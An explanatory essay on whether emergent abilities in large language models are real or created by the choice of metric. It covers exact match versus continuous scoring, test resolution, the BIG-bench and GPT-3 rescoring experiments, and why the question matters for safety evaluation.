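# Are emergent abilities in language models a mirage? The dispute and what it shows about concepts that depend on a metric

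## How abilities were scored, and the 2022 claim of sudden jumps

An emergent ability in language models is one that small models lack and larger models of similar design have. The term spread after Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases in which scores on a task stayed at the level of guessing through several sizes of model and then rose steeply. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that these jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Most of the dispute is about the metric, which is the rule that turns a model's outputs on a task into a number.

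### Tokens, loss and scaling laws

Before a language model processes a text, software cuts it into tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or one or more digits. The model uses the tokens so far to calculate how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text and calculates again. Vocabularies differ in how they split numbers. According to *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), a study of how models do sums, Meta's LLaMA 3 has single tokens for numbers such as 147, while Google's Gemma 2 uses one token per digit.

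Training adjusts the model's parameters (its numerical weights, of which large models have billions) so that it gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of text. Cross-entropy loss measures this progress. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over tokens. A probability of 0.5 for the correct token contributes 0.69 to the average, a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.11, and a probability of 1 contributes 0. Researchers call this quantity pre-training loss when it is computed on the training text.

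"Scale" covers the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the amount of computation. Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications performed during training. A model family is a set of models with the same design but different sizes. For example, Wei and colleagues list eight models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The largest took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train.

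Within such families, loss falls along a straight line when plotted against scale with logarithms on both axes, so every tenfold increase in scale cuts the loss by the same proportion. A formula fitted to this line is called a scaling law, and by 2022 researchers had traced such curves over more than seven orders of magnitude. The pattern holds only if parameters, data and computation grow together. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares these three to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, where a shortage of one limits the yield. The paper adds that scaling laws are commercially useful, because a laboratory that can calculate a model's loss in advance takes much less risk on an expensive training run.

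A user who types in a sum wants the right answer rather than a low loss, so researchers test models by setting them tasks and scoring the results. The task and the metric are separate choices, and most tasks allow several metrics.

### Scoring one answer

Suppose a model is asked for 4237 + 5487, which is 9724, and writes 2724. Exact match is 1 if the whole output string equals the target and 0 otherwise, so the model scores 0, the same as it would for an unrelated output. Token edit distance is the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to turn the output into the target. With one token per digit, the distance here is 1, compared with 4 for an answer with every digit wrong, so by this metric the model's answer is close to correct.

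Token edit distance is finer than exact match, but it measures how similar two strings are, which is only loosely related to skill at addition. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) give the example of a model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724, and point out that this one-token slip is an error of 7,000. An answer of 9725 is off by 1 and gets the same distance. The distance also depends on the vocabulary. If the model had answered 2814, single-digit tokens would give a distance of 3, but a vocabulary that splits the target into 972 and 4, and the answer into 281 and 4, would give a distance of 1.

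Multiple-choice tasks can be scored without a written answer, using the probability the model gives each option. Multiple choice grade is 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The Brier score uses all the probabilities. It is the squared difference between each option's probability and its true value (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), summed over the options and averaged over questions. Lower is better. Here are three invented models of increasing size on one question whose correct answer is B.

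| Model | A | B (correct) | C | D | Multiple choice grade | Brier score | Cross-entropy of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Medium | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.59 | 1.02 |
| Large | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.97 |

The probability of B rises more between the small and the medium model, but the grade stays at zero. Between the medium and the large model, the probability rises by two percentage points and the grade goes from zero to full marks. The average grade over a whole test set can still rise gradually, because models start answering different questions correctly at different sizes. It rises steeply if they start answering many questions correctly at about the same size.

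Exact match and multiple choice grade are all-or-nothing metrics. The Brier score and cross-entropy loss are continuous, so they change with small changes in the model's probabilities. Token edit distance fits loosely with the continuous metrics because it gives partial credit, although it changes in whole-token steps. BLEU and ROUGE, two older metrics that score a text by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference text, also give partial credit.

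### Smooth loss, jumpy tasks

Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built their paper on the contrast between predictable loss and unpredictable abilities. Their clearest case is three-digit addition. GPT-3 models below 6 billion parameters got fewer than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the GPT-3 models, gives 80.2% for the largest model on three-digit addition and 100% on two-digit addition. These are few-shot results, meaning that the prompt shows the model a few solved examples before the new question, and nobody adjusts the parameters for the task.

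Two further cases came from other laboratories. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects from history to law where guessing scores 25%, DeepMind's Gopher models below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. In the second case, the share of programs written by Google models that solved the assigned problem rose from 6% to 13% as the model grew from 68 to 138 billion parameters. This is by far the weakest of the three cases, because the score roughly doubled when the model doubled in size, and it was still low.

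Ganguli and colleagues argue that loss can change smoothly even when performance on individual tasks does not, because each task is a tiny part of everything a model might produce. Performance on one task can therefore change fast while the overall loss hardly moves, much as the weather on a given day varies more than the seasonal average. This argument shows that the two facts are compatible, but it does not predict which task will jump or when, and they admit that they do not know.

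In the same year, Srivastava and a large group of co-authors published BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tasks for language models that supplied the largest share of that period's examples of emergence. According to Berti and colleagues, the group rated each task for "linearity" and "breakthroughness". Breakthroughness was high where performance jumped at some scale, as it did on identifying figures of speech and on arithmetic with altered rules. The group also noticed at the time that the jumps disappeared under smoother metrics that give partial credit.

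Schaeffer and colleagues reproduce a formula from the BIG-bench paper for measuring such leaps. Order the models by size and call their scores y₁, y₂ and so on. Then

score = ± (highest y − lowest y) / √(median of the squared steps between neighbouring sizes)

with a plus sign if the highest score belongs to a larger model than the lowest. The formula divides the total gain by the size of a typical step. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% take steps of 5, 10 and 70 points; the typical step is 10, the total gain 85, and the result 8.5. Had they climbed evenly, from 5% through 33% and 62% to 90%, the result would be about 3. Since y is whatever the metric returns, the same outputs from the same models can get a high value under one metric and a low one under another.

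### What counted as emergent

Most later work took its definition from Wei and colleagues, who call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They add that such an ability can't be predicted by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models. Their general idea of emergence, that enough change in quantity brings a change in kind, goes back to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different".

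In practice, an ability counts as absent when a model scores near random guessing and present when it scores well above that. Wei and colleagues conclude ("thus") from the ability's absence in smaller models and presence in larger ones that nobody could have foreseen the larger models' performance by extrapolating from the smaller ones. This inference is sound if the extrapolation uses only the scores, since extending a flat line at chance predicts chance at every size. But it doesn't rule out predicting the rise from some other measurement of the small models, such as the probability they gave to the right answer, which might have been changing all along.

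The definition also doesn't specify a metric. An ability counts as present when the score on some benchmark exceeds chance, and the benchmark's creators had usually chosen how to compute that score. Two researchers who tested the same models on the same questions but used different metrics could therefore disagree about whether an ability is emergent without either making a mistake.

The main cases come from five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. The table below lists some of the cases from Wei and colleagues. The last column gives a model's training computation divided by that of the next smaller model in its family.

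| Task | Family | Last size near chance (parameters) | First size above chance (parameters) | Training FLOP at that size | Step in computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | ×1.9 |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | ×14 |
| MMLU | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 280 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ | ×43 |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 7.1 billion | 70 billion | 5.6 × 10²³ | ×66 |
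| Word in Context | PaLM | 62 billion | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | ×9 |

Both steep rises fall in wide gaps between the models tested. The data include no Gopher model between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters, so the steep part of Gopher's MMLU curve is a line between two models that differ by a factor of 43 in computation. A sudden jump or a steady rise between them would produce the same two points. On three-digit addition, the step up to 13 billion parameters is less than a doubling, but the score there reached only 8%. The rise from 8% to 80% came between that model and the next, which used 14 times as much computation.

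Word in Context is the best case for the claim about prediction. The test gives a model two sentences that share a word and asks whether the word has the same meaning in both. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance with one solved example in the prompt. Its makers suspected the architecture or the objective of predicting the next token, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Chinchilla failed too. Then PaLM, which has the same general design as GPT-3, failed at 62 billion parameters and passed at 540 billion. GPT-3's makers were well placed to judge, but they had guessed wrongly from a flat curve what would fix the failure, which turned out to be more scale.

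Wei and Tay (2022) made the strongest version of the claim in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, a post on Google's research blog. They wrote that "no model showed smooth improvement in behavior on any of these tasks", referring to arithmetic, MMLU and Word in Context. Scores depended very little on model size up to a threshold, then rose sharply.

Wei and colleagues extended the claim to techniques, calling a way of prompting or further training a model emergent if it does nothing, or does harm, until the model is large enough. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, beat ordinary prompting only from about 10²³ FLOP, or roughly 100 billion parameters. Further training on tasks phrased as instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks, but helped at 68 billion. The threshold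 was much lower for training a model to write out its working for eight-digit additions, which helped from 40 million parameters.

### Counting the cases

To see how common emergence was, two of Wei and colleagues' co-authors sorted all 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. They listed 67 tasks as emergent, 58 on which performance rose smoothly, 45 on which no model beat chance, and 40 that fitted none of these descriptions, for instance because the test had too few questions. They chose not to use an automatic rule because "near-random" has no sharp boundary and a rule would only have hidden the judgement. That is a fair reason, and the two sorters agreed with confidence on every task they labelled emergent, but the boundaries between categories remain unclear. Berti and colleagues name the identification of chemical elements among BIG-bench's high-breakthrough tasks, whereas the hand-sorted lists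 place it among those that improved smoothly. TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, is among the headline cases because Gopher passed chance only at 280 billion parameters, but the BIG-bench task of that name is listed among those where models beat chance at no particular scale.

The sorting showed no clear pattern in which kinds of task jump. Analogical reasoning and word sense disambiguation had high shares of emergent tasks, but logical reasoning did not, and arithmetic had a low share even though it had supplied the first famous example. If no feature of a task predicts a jump, jumps are harder to forecast, which supports the claim that they are unpredictable, whatever the shape of the curves.

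The most widely repeated number is 137, from Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, a list on his website. It consists of the 67 BIG-bench tasks, 51 of the subjects in MMLU, 7 single tasks from other papers and 12 prompting or training techniques. So 118 of the 137 come from two benchmarks, and Wei could have counted MMLU as one ability or as 57, one for each subject. The list shows that jumps were common in the benchmarks of the day, but it is of little use as a count of separate abilities.

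Wei and colleagues also wrote that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, and that better data or methods can lower it. In their own material, PaLM with 62 billion parameters passed 14 BIG-bench tasks that the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models failed, though it had fewer parameters and used less training computation than either. Smaller models have since learned to add. *Modular Arithmetic* reports scores on simple addition of 100% for LLaMA 3 with 8 billion parameters, 99% for OLMo 2 with 7 billion and 98.5% for Gemma 2 with 9 billion. None of them had special training in arithmetic, and all are smaller than the GPT-3 model that scored 8% on three-digit sums.

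In the first public version of their abstract, Wei and colleagues wrote that emergence "implies" that more scaling could add further abilities. In the version published in a journal later that year, they wrote only that it "raises the question" of whether more scaling could do so. Only the weaker wording is defensible, because past jumps on some tasks do not guarantee jumps on others. The paper also acknowledges that some abilities may never appear, for example on tasks far from anything in the training text. In his list of 137 abilities, Wei kept the stronger view and expected further scaling to unlock more.

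### What the 2022 paper already conceded about metrics

Wei and colleagues themselves acknowledged that scoring long answers by exact match "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". A model can improve steadily at predicting each token of an answer for a long time before it gets whole answers right.

They tested the idea on six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA showed a jump. Three required the model to write an answer (arithmetic with altered rules, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, and unscrambling words), and three were multiple choice. For each task they plotted cross-entropy loss beside the usual metric. They stated beforehand that if loss was also flat wherever the usual metric was flat, the small models were not improving, but if loss fell there, the models were improving in a way the usual metric didn't show.

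Loss fell on all six tasks as models grew. Up to about 27 billion parameters, the usual scores stayed near chance while the models gave more and more probability to the correct answers. On the written tasks, however, the fall in loss was not perfectly even, and the curves had an "elbow" at the scale where the usual metric began to rise sharply. On the multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong options moved together for a long stretch, and accuracy rose as they separated. Loss can improve without any gain in accuracy because the model's choice depends on which option is most probable, and the right option is no more likely to be chosen if the probabilities of the wrong ones rise just as much.

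The 2022 paper considered the metric an incomplete explanation of the jumps. One reason was that all-or-nothing scoring of the final answer may hide progress on problems with several steps, but it does not explain why the quality of the intermediate steps rises above chance. Another was that jumps also occur on classification tasks such as MMLU and Word in Context, which don't require a long string to be correct. Errors compounding over many tokens can't explain those jumps, but the metric might still, since accuracy on a multiple-choice question is also all-or-nothing.

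The published version makes a better argument by plotting three written tasks under every metric that BIG-bench provides, including BLEU, ROUGE and other metrics with partial credit. The jump appears under all of them. Three tasks is a small sample, and metrics that count shared words give little partial credit when the answer is a single number. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that exact match alone causes the jumps.

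The last reason is that falling loss showed something was improving, but Wei and colleagues could not use it to predict the scale at which accuracy would rise. Their evidence therefore weakens the claim that small models lack the ability, since those models had some of it, but does not weaken the claim that the rise in accuracy is unpredictable.

### Why the claim mattered for AI safety

People who worry about harm from AI systems took up the claim because it would make tests on small models less reliable. A laboratory can examine small models cheaply before it trains a large one. But if a dangerous ability can be wholly absent at one size and present at the next, finding nothing dangerous in the small model doesn't show that the large one is safe. Ganguli and colleagues argue that although their own examples were harmless, harmful abilities might arise in the same way and be hard to anticipate.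 They think predictable loss makes this worse, because it gives laboratories a reason to build larger models but doesn't show what those models will be able to do. Wei and colleagues add that nobody deliberately trains models to have few-shot abilities, so risks could also appear unplanned.

To illustrate such harm, Ganguli and colleagues asked language models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict whether defendants in Florida would reoffend, using data on COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool. The models were not built for this task. The largest reached 63% accuracy, compared with 66% for COMPAS. When the prompt mentioned race, that model's rate of false alarms was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. The disparity grew smoothly with size from about 12 billion parameters, and in a separate test, so did the toxicity of the text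 that models produced. These harms came as a surprise because nobody had thought to look for them, and a smoother metric would not have changed that.

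## The argument that the metric creates the jump

Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford University argue that the small models in the 2022 examples were already improving with size, but the metric did not show it. Their paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS 2023, a major machine learning conference.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) split the definition of an emergent ability into two properties. Sharpness means the ability goes from absent to present almost at once as models grow. Unpredictability means nobody can foresee the model size at which this will happen. They argue that steady improvement can look sharp and unpredictable because the metric distorts it, because the test has too few questions to register the low scores of small models, or because researchers have tested too few large models to see the rise in between. They consider the metric the main cause.

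### From falling loss to a late rise

The derivation starts from a scaling law. For a model with N parameters, suppose that the loss per token on the task is

loss(N) = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is negative, so that loss falls as N grows. The argument doesn't need this exact formula, only a smooth fall. Since loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, that probability is

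p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

which climbs smoothly towards 1 as models grow.

Now suppose the answer has L tokens and the researcher scores it by exact match, so that every token must be right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

expected exact match ≈ p^L

Token edit distance counts the wrong tokens instead, and each of the L tokens is wrong with probability 1 − p, so

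expected token edit distance ≈ L(1 − p)

These formulas are from the paper's main text. The appendix defines ε as the error rate but gives the edit distance as L(1 − ε). That can't be right, because the distance would then grow as the model improved.

The formulas give the following values for a five-token answer. The last column is the chance that a model gets every question wrong on a 100-question test.

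| Probability of each correct token (p) | Loss per token | Expected exact match (p⁵) | Expected token edit distance, 5(1 − p) | Chance of no correct answer in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.002 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.031 | 2.5 | 4% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.168 | 1.5 | practically 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.590 | 0.5 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.951 | 0.05 | practically 0 |

When p rises from 0.30 to 0.50, the edit distance falls by one token and exact match gains 3 percentage points, which is hard to see on a plot that runs from 0 to 100%. When p rises by the same amount from 0.70 to 0.90, the edit distance again falls by one token, but exact match gains 42 points. In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump grows steadily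 with training, while the share of successful attempts stays near zero and then rises sharply.

On the plots that researchers normally use, with model size on a logarithmic axis, longer answers make the rise later but not steeper. Expected exact match is exp(−L(N/c)^α), so changing the answer length L has the same effect as changing c, which slides the whole curve sideways without altering its shape. A five-token answer therefore gives the same S-shaped curve as a one-token answer, only at larger sizes, and the steepness depends on α alone. The shift leaves more of the flat part of the curve among the small models where researchers are looking. Miranda, one of the three Stanford researchers, suggested in a 2024 interview that length does affect steepness. He expected sharp jumps even for single-token answers, and worse ones for longer answers.

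The GPT-3 scores on three-digit addition allow a rough check. With α at about −0.93, the curve passes through 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion, and it predicts about 0.6% at 6 billion. That prediction agrees with the reported scores of under 1% for models below that size. One smooth curve can therefore reproduce the best-known jump, but only if the loss on the whole answer falls from about 2.5 to 0.22, an elevenfold drop for a thirteenfold increase in parameters. Loss on ordinary text falls far more slowly than that. The formula explains how a fast, smooth improvement on the tokens of a sum produces a late rise in correct sums, but it doesn't explain why performance on the tokens improves so fast.

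Multiple choice needs a separate argument, because the model doesn't have to get a string of tokens right. In the simplified version that Schaeffer and colleagues plot, with two options, the grade goes from 0 to 1 as soon as the correct option's probability passes one half, however gradually that probability rises. This is their answer to Wei and colleagues' point that compounding errors can't explain jumps on classification tasks. The argument works for a single question, but the average over a test rises steeply only if the correct option becomes the most probable on many questions at about the same model size, and the derivation gives no reason to expect this.

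### Tests with too few questions

A model that can sometimes do a task may still score zero on a test of it. The resolution of a test is the smallest difference in performance that it can detect, and a test of 100 questions can't record a score between 0 and 1%. A model with a 0.30 probability of getting each token right will get about one five-token answer in 410 right. On 100 questions it will most likely get none right, and a researcher will conclude that it lacks the ability. The test would need about 1,230 questions for the model to have a 95% chance of getting at least one right.

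On a multiple-choice test of 100 questions with four options each, a model that guesses scores 25% on average, but its score typically varies by about 4 points either way. A small model with a true accuracy of 27% therefore looks the same as one that guesses.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, tested the point about resolution on models they had trained, with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They repeated questions instead of adding more, having a model answer the same one up to 100,000 times, until one or two answers were correct. The success rate was the share of attempts that were correct. Some of the small models succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, and the rate rose steadily with size. One of the tasks was Emoji Movie, naming a film from a row of emoji, which researchers had cited as a case of emergence. This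 is good evidence for the claim about resolution, because the standard for a correct answer stayed the same. The method doesn't work for multiple choice, where correct guesses hide such small differences.

Hu and colleagues nevertheless reject the other half of the argument. They object that a smoother metric can't explain why exact match itself suddenly rises, and exact match is what they want to know about. They also found cases that the formula doesn't fit. The formula becomes a straight line with slope α when log(−log(success rate)) is plotted against the logarithm of model size. On five of eight BIG-bench tasks built around deliberately odd input-output patterns, the curve bent away from the line toward faster and faster improvement. The other three curves lacked one or two points because the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

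Needing several correct steps doesn't explain the bend. Hu and colleagues prove that if the steps of a problem each follow the formula but improve at different rates, the chance of getting all of them right grows increasingly slowly relative to the straight line, because the hardest step limits it. If the rates are equal, the line stays straight and only shifts sideways, as described above. Multiplying over steps can therefore delay a rise but can't speed it up. The measurements are limited to 20 questions per task and models of at most 2.4 billion parameters, so they show only that some curves may be steeper than the formula allows.

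### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the GPT family because OpenAI let outsiders query it. They collected answers to two kinds of problem, multiplication of two 2-digit numbers and addition of two 4-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. They ran the models both with the most probable token chosen every time and with tokens drawn at random according to their probabilities. Their explanation made three predictions:

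- Replacing exact match with token edit distance, while keeping the same outputs, should turn the jump into a gradual improvement.
- With enough test questions, even the small models should score above chance on exact match.
- As answers get longer, exact match should fall roughly geometrically (by a constant factor per token) and edit distance should grow roughly in proportion to the length.

All three predictions held. Under exact match, the models showed the familiar late rise when the target was 4 or 5 digits long. Under edit distance, scores for the same outputs improved with each increase in model size. With extra test questions, every model in the family scored above chance.

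The rescoring is the most convincing part of the argument because only the metric changed. If the smaller models had produced nothing but unrelated numbers, their edit distance would also have been flat. But the test used just four models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the next, so edit distance could have changed suddenly between those two sizes and still produced the same four points. Many of the original examples have the same weakness. The paper also infers predictability from how the plots look. A stricter test would have fitted a curve to the three smaller models' scores and used it to predict the largest model's score.

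The formula treats an answer of L digits as L tokens, but GPT-3 does not always give each digit its own token. Singh and Strouse (2024) point out in *Tokenization counts* that GPT-3's vocabulary was built from common character sequences, so 710 may have its own token while 711 does not. Two answers with the same number of digits can therefore have different numbers of tokens, and an error in one token can make one or several digits wrong. The scores still fell with length roughly as predicted, so this probably makes the result less precise rather than overturning it.

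### Are all tokens equally hard?

Schaeffer and colleagues state in a footnote that the independence assumption is false, but defend it by noting that the resulting curves resemble the published ones. Part of the assumption is unnecessary. Researchers compute the loss on each token given the correct earlier tokens. By the chain rule of probability, multiplying the corresponding probabilities gives the exact chance that a model sampling from its predicted probabilities will write the correct string, even if one error makes another more likely. The formula p^L also assumes that the probability is the same at every position and in every question.

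Differences in difficulty between questions can greatly change the shape of the curve. Suppose a model has p = 1 for every token in half the questions and p = 0.40 in the rest. Its average p is 0.70, and the expected edit distance is 1.5, as in the table. But it gets about 50% of the answers completely right, not the 17% that the formula gives. If growing models master questions one after another like this, exact match rises about as evenly as the average token probability, and the metric creates no jump. The argument therefore requires a test whose questions are about equally hard for a given model. That is plausible for sums of a fixed length, but less so for a mixed collection of exam questions.

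The tokens in the answer to a sum can differ in difficulty. Singh and Strouse had GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3, add numbers of seven to nine digits. Its vocabulary splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left. When the answer had more digits than either of the numbers added, GPT-3.5 got only 8% of the sums right. If the answer were three equally hard tokens, a score that low would mean getting the first token wrong more than half the time. But the first three digits were always right, and in nearly every wrong answer the fourth digit was wrong. Inserting commas to group the digits from the right, as people write them, removed this pattern. In the main experiment, which also included sums whose answers had no extra digit, commas raised accuracy from 76% to 98%. Because the errors were concentrated in one token, p^L with a single average p describes the model's accuracy badly.

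The formula probably underestimates accuracy on long answers in ordinary language. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), a paper on how errors accumulate in long outputs, cites a measurement by Fang and colleagues in which about 9% of the tokens in natural text were "key" tokens. Models with lower perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on those tokens did better on tasks, with a correlation of about −0.96. Perplexity on the other 91% had almost no relation to task performance. A long answer may therefore depend on only a few of its tokens, unlike the unusual case of exact match on arithmetic, where every token counts. In that case, L in the formula should be much smaller than the length of the text for long answers.

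### Which metrics showed jumps in BIG-bench

Google and DeepMind had not opened their models to outside queries, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published results for those models. They reasoned that if an ability is really emergent, a given model family should show a jump on the task under any reasonable metric. If the metric creates the jump, jumps should appear mostly under a few metrics.

They first searched the BIG-bench results with the formula for leaps described above, which they call the emergence score. It divides the total gain by a typical step, calculated from the median of the squared steps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), a study of differences between training runs, compares this with the benchmark's formula for "linearity", which uses the mean instead. A single huge step raises the mean but has little effect on the median. The four models in the earlier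 example, with scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, therefore get 8.5 for emergence but only 2.1 for linearity. An even climb would give the same value for both.

The median also makes the emergence score unreliable on flat curves. If five models score 25.0%, 25.1%, 25.0%, 25.2% and 30.0% on a four-option test, the total gain is only 5 points, but the typical step is so small that the emergence score is about 32, nearly four times that of the model family that went from 5% to 90%. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore treat a high score as only a hint. Of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-bench, at most 5 showed possible emergence by this measure.

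Schaeffer and colleagues then used Wei's published list of emergent tasks, which was sorted by hand. On that list, jumps appeared under 4 of the 39 metrics, and two of these, multiple choice grade and exact match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. This is the paper's most quoted result, but it is weaker than it looks. The paper doesn't give the share of all BIG-bench tasks that have one of those two as their preferred metric. If the share were 92%, the two would account for about 92% of the jumps even if the metric made no difference. The 39 metrics also don't all score the same abilities. Several measure gender bias and one measures fairness, all on specialised tasks, so the absence of jumps under them is little evidence about arithmetic or word meanings. But Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-bench often scores one task by several metrics, which makes the absence of jumps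 under the others more informative.

The fairer comparison holds the task and the outputs fixed. BIG-bench had published the outputs of Google's LaMDA models, so Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped under multiple choice grade and rescored the outputs with the Brier score. The jumps disappeared. The experiment has the same design as the GPT-3 one but uses another model family and another kind of task. However, a Brier score can improve while a model is still guessing.

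In 2022, Wei and colleagues plotted three written tasks under all the metrics available, including some that give partial credit, and the jump remained, which is evidence against the argument that the metric creates it. In their appendix, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that two of those metrics can themselves change sharply. BLEU multiplies together the shares of matching single words, pairs, triples and four-word sequences, so a zero for any of them makes the whole score zero. The three-word output "hello there general" scores 0 against an identical reference text because it contains no sequence of four words. In Schaeffer and colleagues' simulations, a version of ROUGE also dropped sharply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%. So a metric that allows partial credit can still give nearly none to short or faulty answers. This weakens the objection, though rescoring those three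 tasks with token edit distance would have been stronger evidence than a simulation.

Schaeffer and colleagues also raise the problem of multiple comparisons. If researchers look at enough curves, a few will seem to jump by chance. They count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, and put the number of combinations at roughly a million. The product is 88,000, and the real number is lower because no task uses every metric. The warning is sound for anyone who picks one striking curve out of BIG-bench. But chance can't explain most cases, since the hand-sorting classed 67 of 210 tasks as emergent, and GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla all jumped on MMLU. Chance is also a different explanation from the one in the main argument, because a chance jump would disappear on a second test with the same metric, whereas a jump created by the metric would come back every time.

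### Making jumps in image models

The last test in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" changed the metric to create a jump rather than remove one. It used image models that improved smoothly, because the researchers knew of no reports of sudden new abilities in image models as they got larger.

In one experiment, researchers trained autoencoders of various sizes on CIFAR100, a collection of small photographs. An autoencoder is a network trained to squeeze an image through a narrow layer and then rebuild it. As the narrow layer widened, the average squared error of the rebuilt images fell smoothly. The researchers then defined a new metric, the share of test images with an error below a cutoff c. For suitable values of c, such as 0.003, this share stayed near zero for the smaller networks and then rose steeply for larger ones.

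Two further experiments imitated exact match by giving a network credit only when it classified every item in a group correctly. In the first, transformers (the type of network behind language models) learned to classify handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually with size, but accuracy on whole sequences rose late. In the second, networks of an older design read sets of handwritten digits. By the same arithmetic as in the table, a network that reads 60% of single digits correctly gets a set of ten right 0.6% of the time, one that reads 90% correctly manages 35%, and one that reads 99% correctly manages 90%. Independence is a safe assumption here because the digits in a set are unrelated.

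Miranda describes the two halves of the paper as a single design. The team made the jumps vanish in language models by replacing harsh metrics with soft ones, then made jumps appear in image models by doing the reverse. Together the experiments prove that a choice of metric is enough to produce a curve like the published ones, but not that it produced each of them. Proving that would require rescoring the outputs in each reported case. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for two arithmetic tasks with GPT-3 and for a selection of multiple-choice tasks with LaMDA. They could not do it for PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, which were closed to outsiders. Their rescoring therefore leaves out Word in Context, where only the largest PaLM model succeeded and the claim of unpredictability was strongest, and two of the three model families that jumped on MMLU.

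The image experiments also depended on choosing a suitable cutoff or sequence length after seeing how the networks performed, whereas most of the benchmark designers of 2022 had chosen their metrics without considering how scores would look plotted against model size. This difference doesn't affect the mathematics, but it does make it less obvious that the published jumps are artefacts of the same kind.

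### How much the paper claims

The strength of the claim varied between versions. In the abstract of the first version, posted on 28 April 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that, for the same outputs, a researcher can choose a metric that makes an ability look emergent or one that doesn't. This claim is about what is possible, although they also suggested that existing claims of emergence were products of the researchers' analyses. The abstracts of the second version, posted on 22 May, and the conference paper make a causal claim, that emergent abilities appear "due to the researcher's choice of metric" and not because of fundamental changes in the models.

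The abstract became firmer between the preprint and the conference version, but the body of the paper became more cautious. In the preprint, the choice of metric is "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the conference version, it is "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". The conference version is also more cautious about a rival theory. Caballero and colleagues had proposed that the scaling law itself can bend at certain sizes, in which case some jumps would be real. The preprint only contrasts this with the idea that researchers induce the jumps, while the conference version allows that each explanation could be true for some abilities.

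In their limitations, Schaeffer and colleagues write that "nothing in this paper should be interpreted as claiming" that language models are incapable of emergent abilities. They say only that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages", produced by the way researchers analysed the results. The evidence supports only this narrower claim. It covers the cases they rescored and makes the explanation plausible for others with the same metrics, but the title and abstract invite a much broader reading.

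Many readers took the broader reading, and some coverage encouraged it. *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford's own AI institute, HAI, quotes Schaeffer as saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric", and adds that artificial general intelligence will be foreseeable. It also gives the number of metrics as 29, while the paper has 39. More recent accounts are usually more careful. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines emergent abilities much as the 2022 paper did and describes their suddenness as contested, but it still presents the smooth curves under continuous metrics as an established fact.

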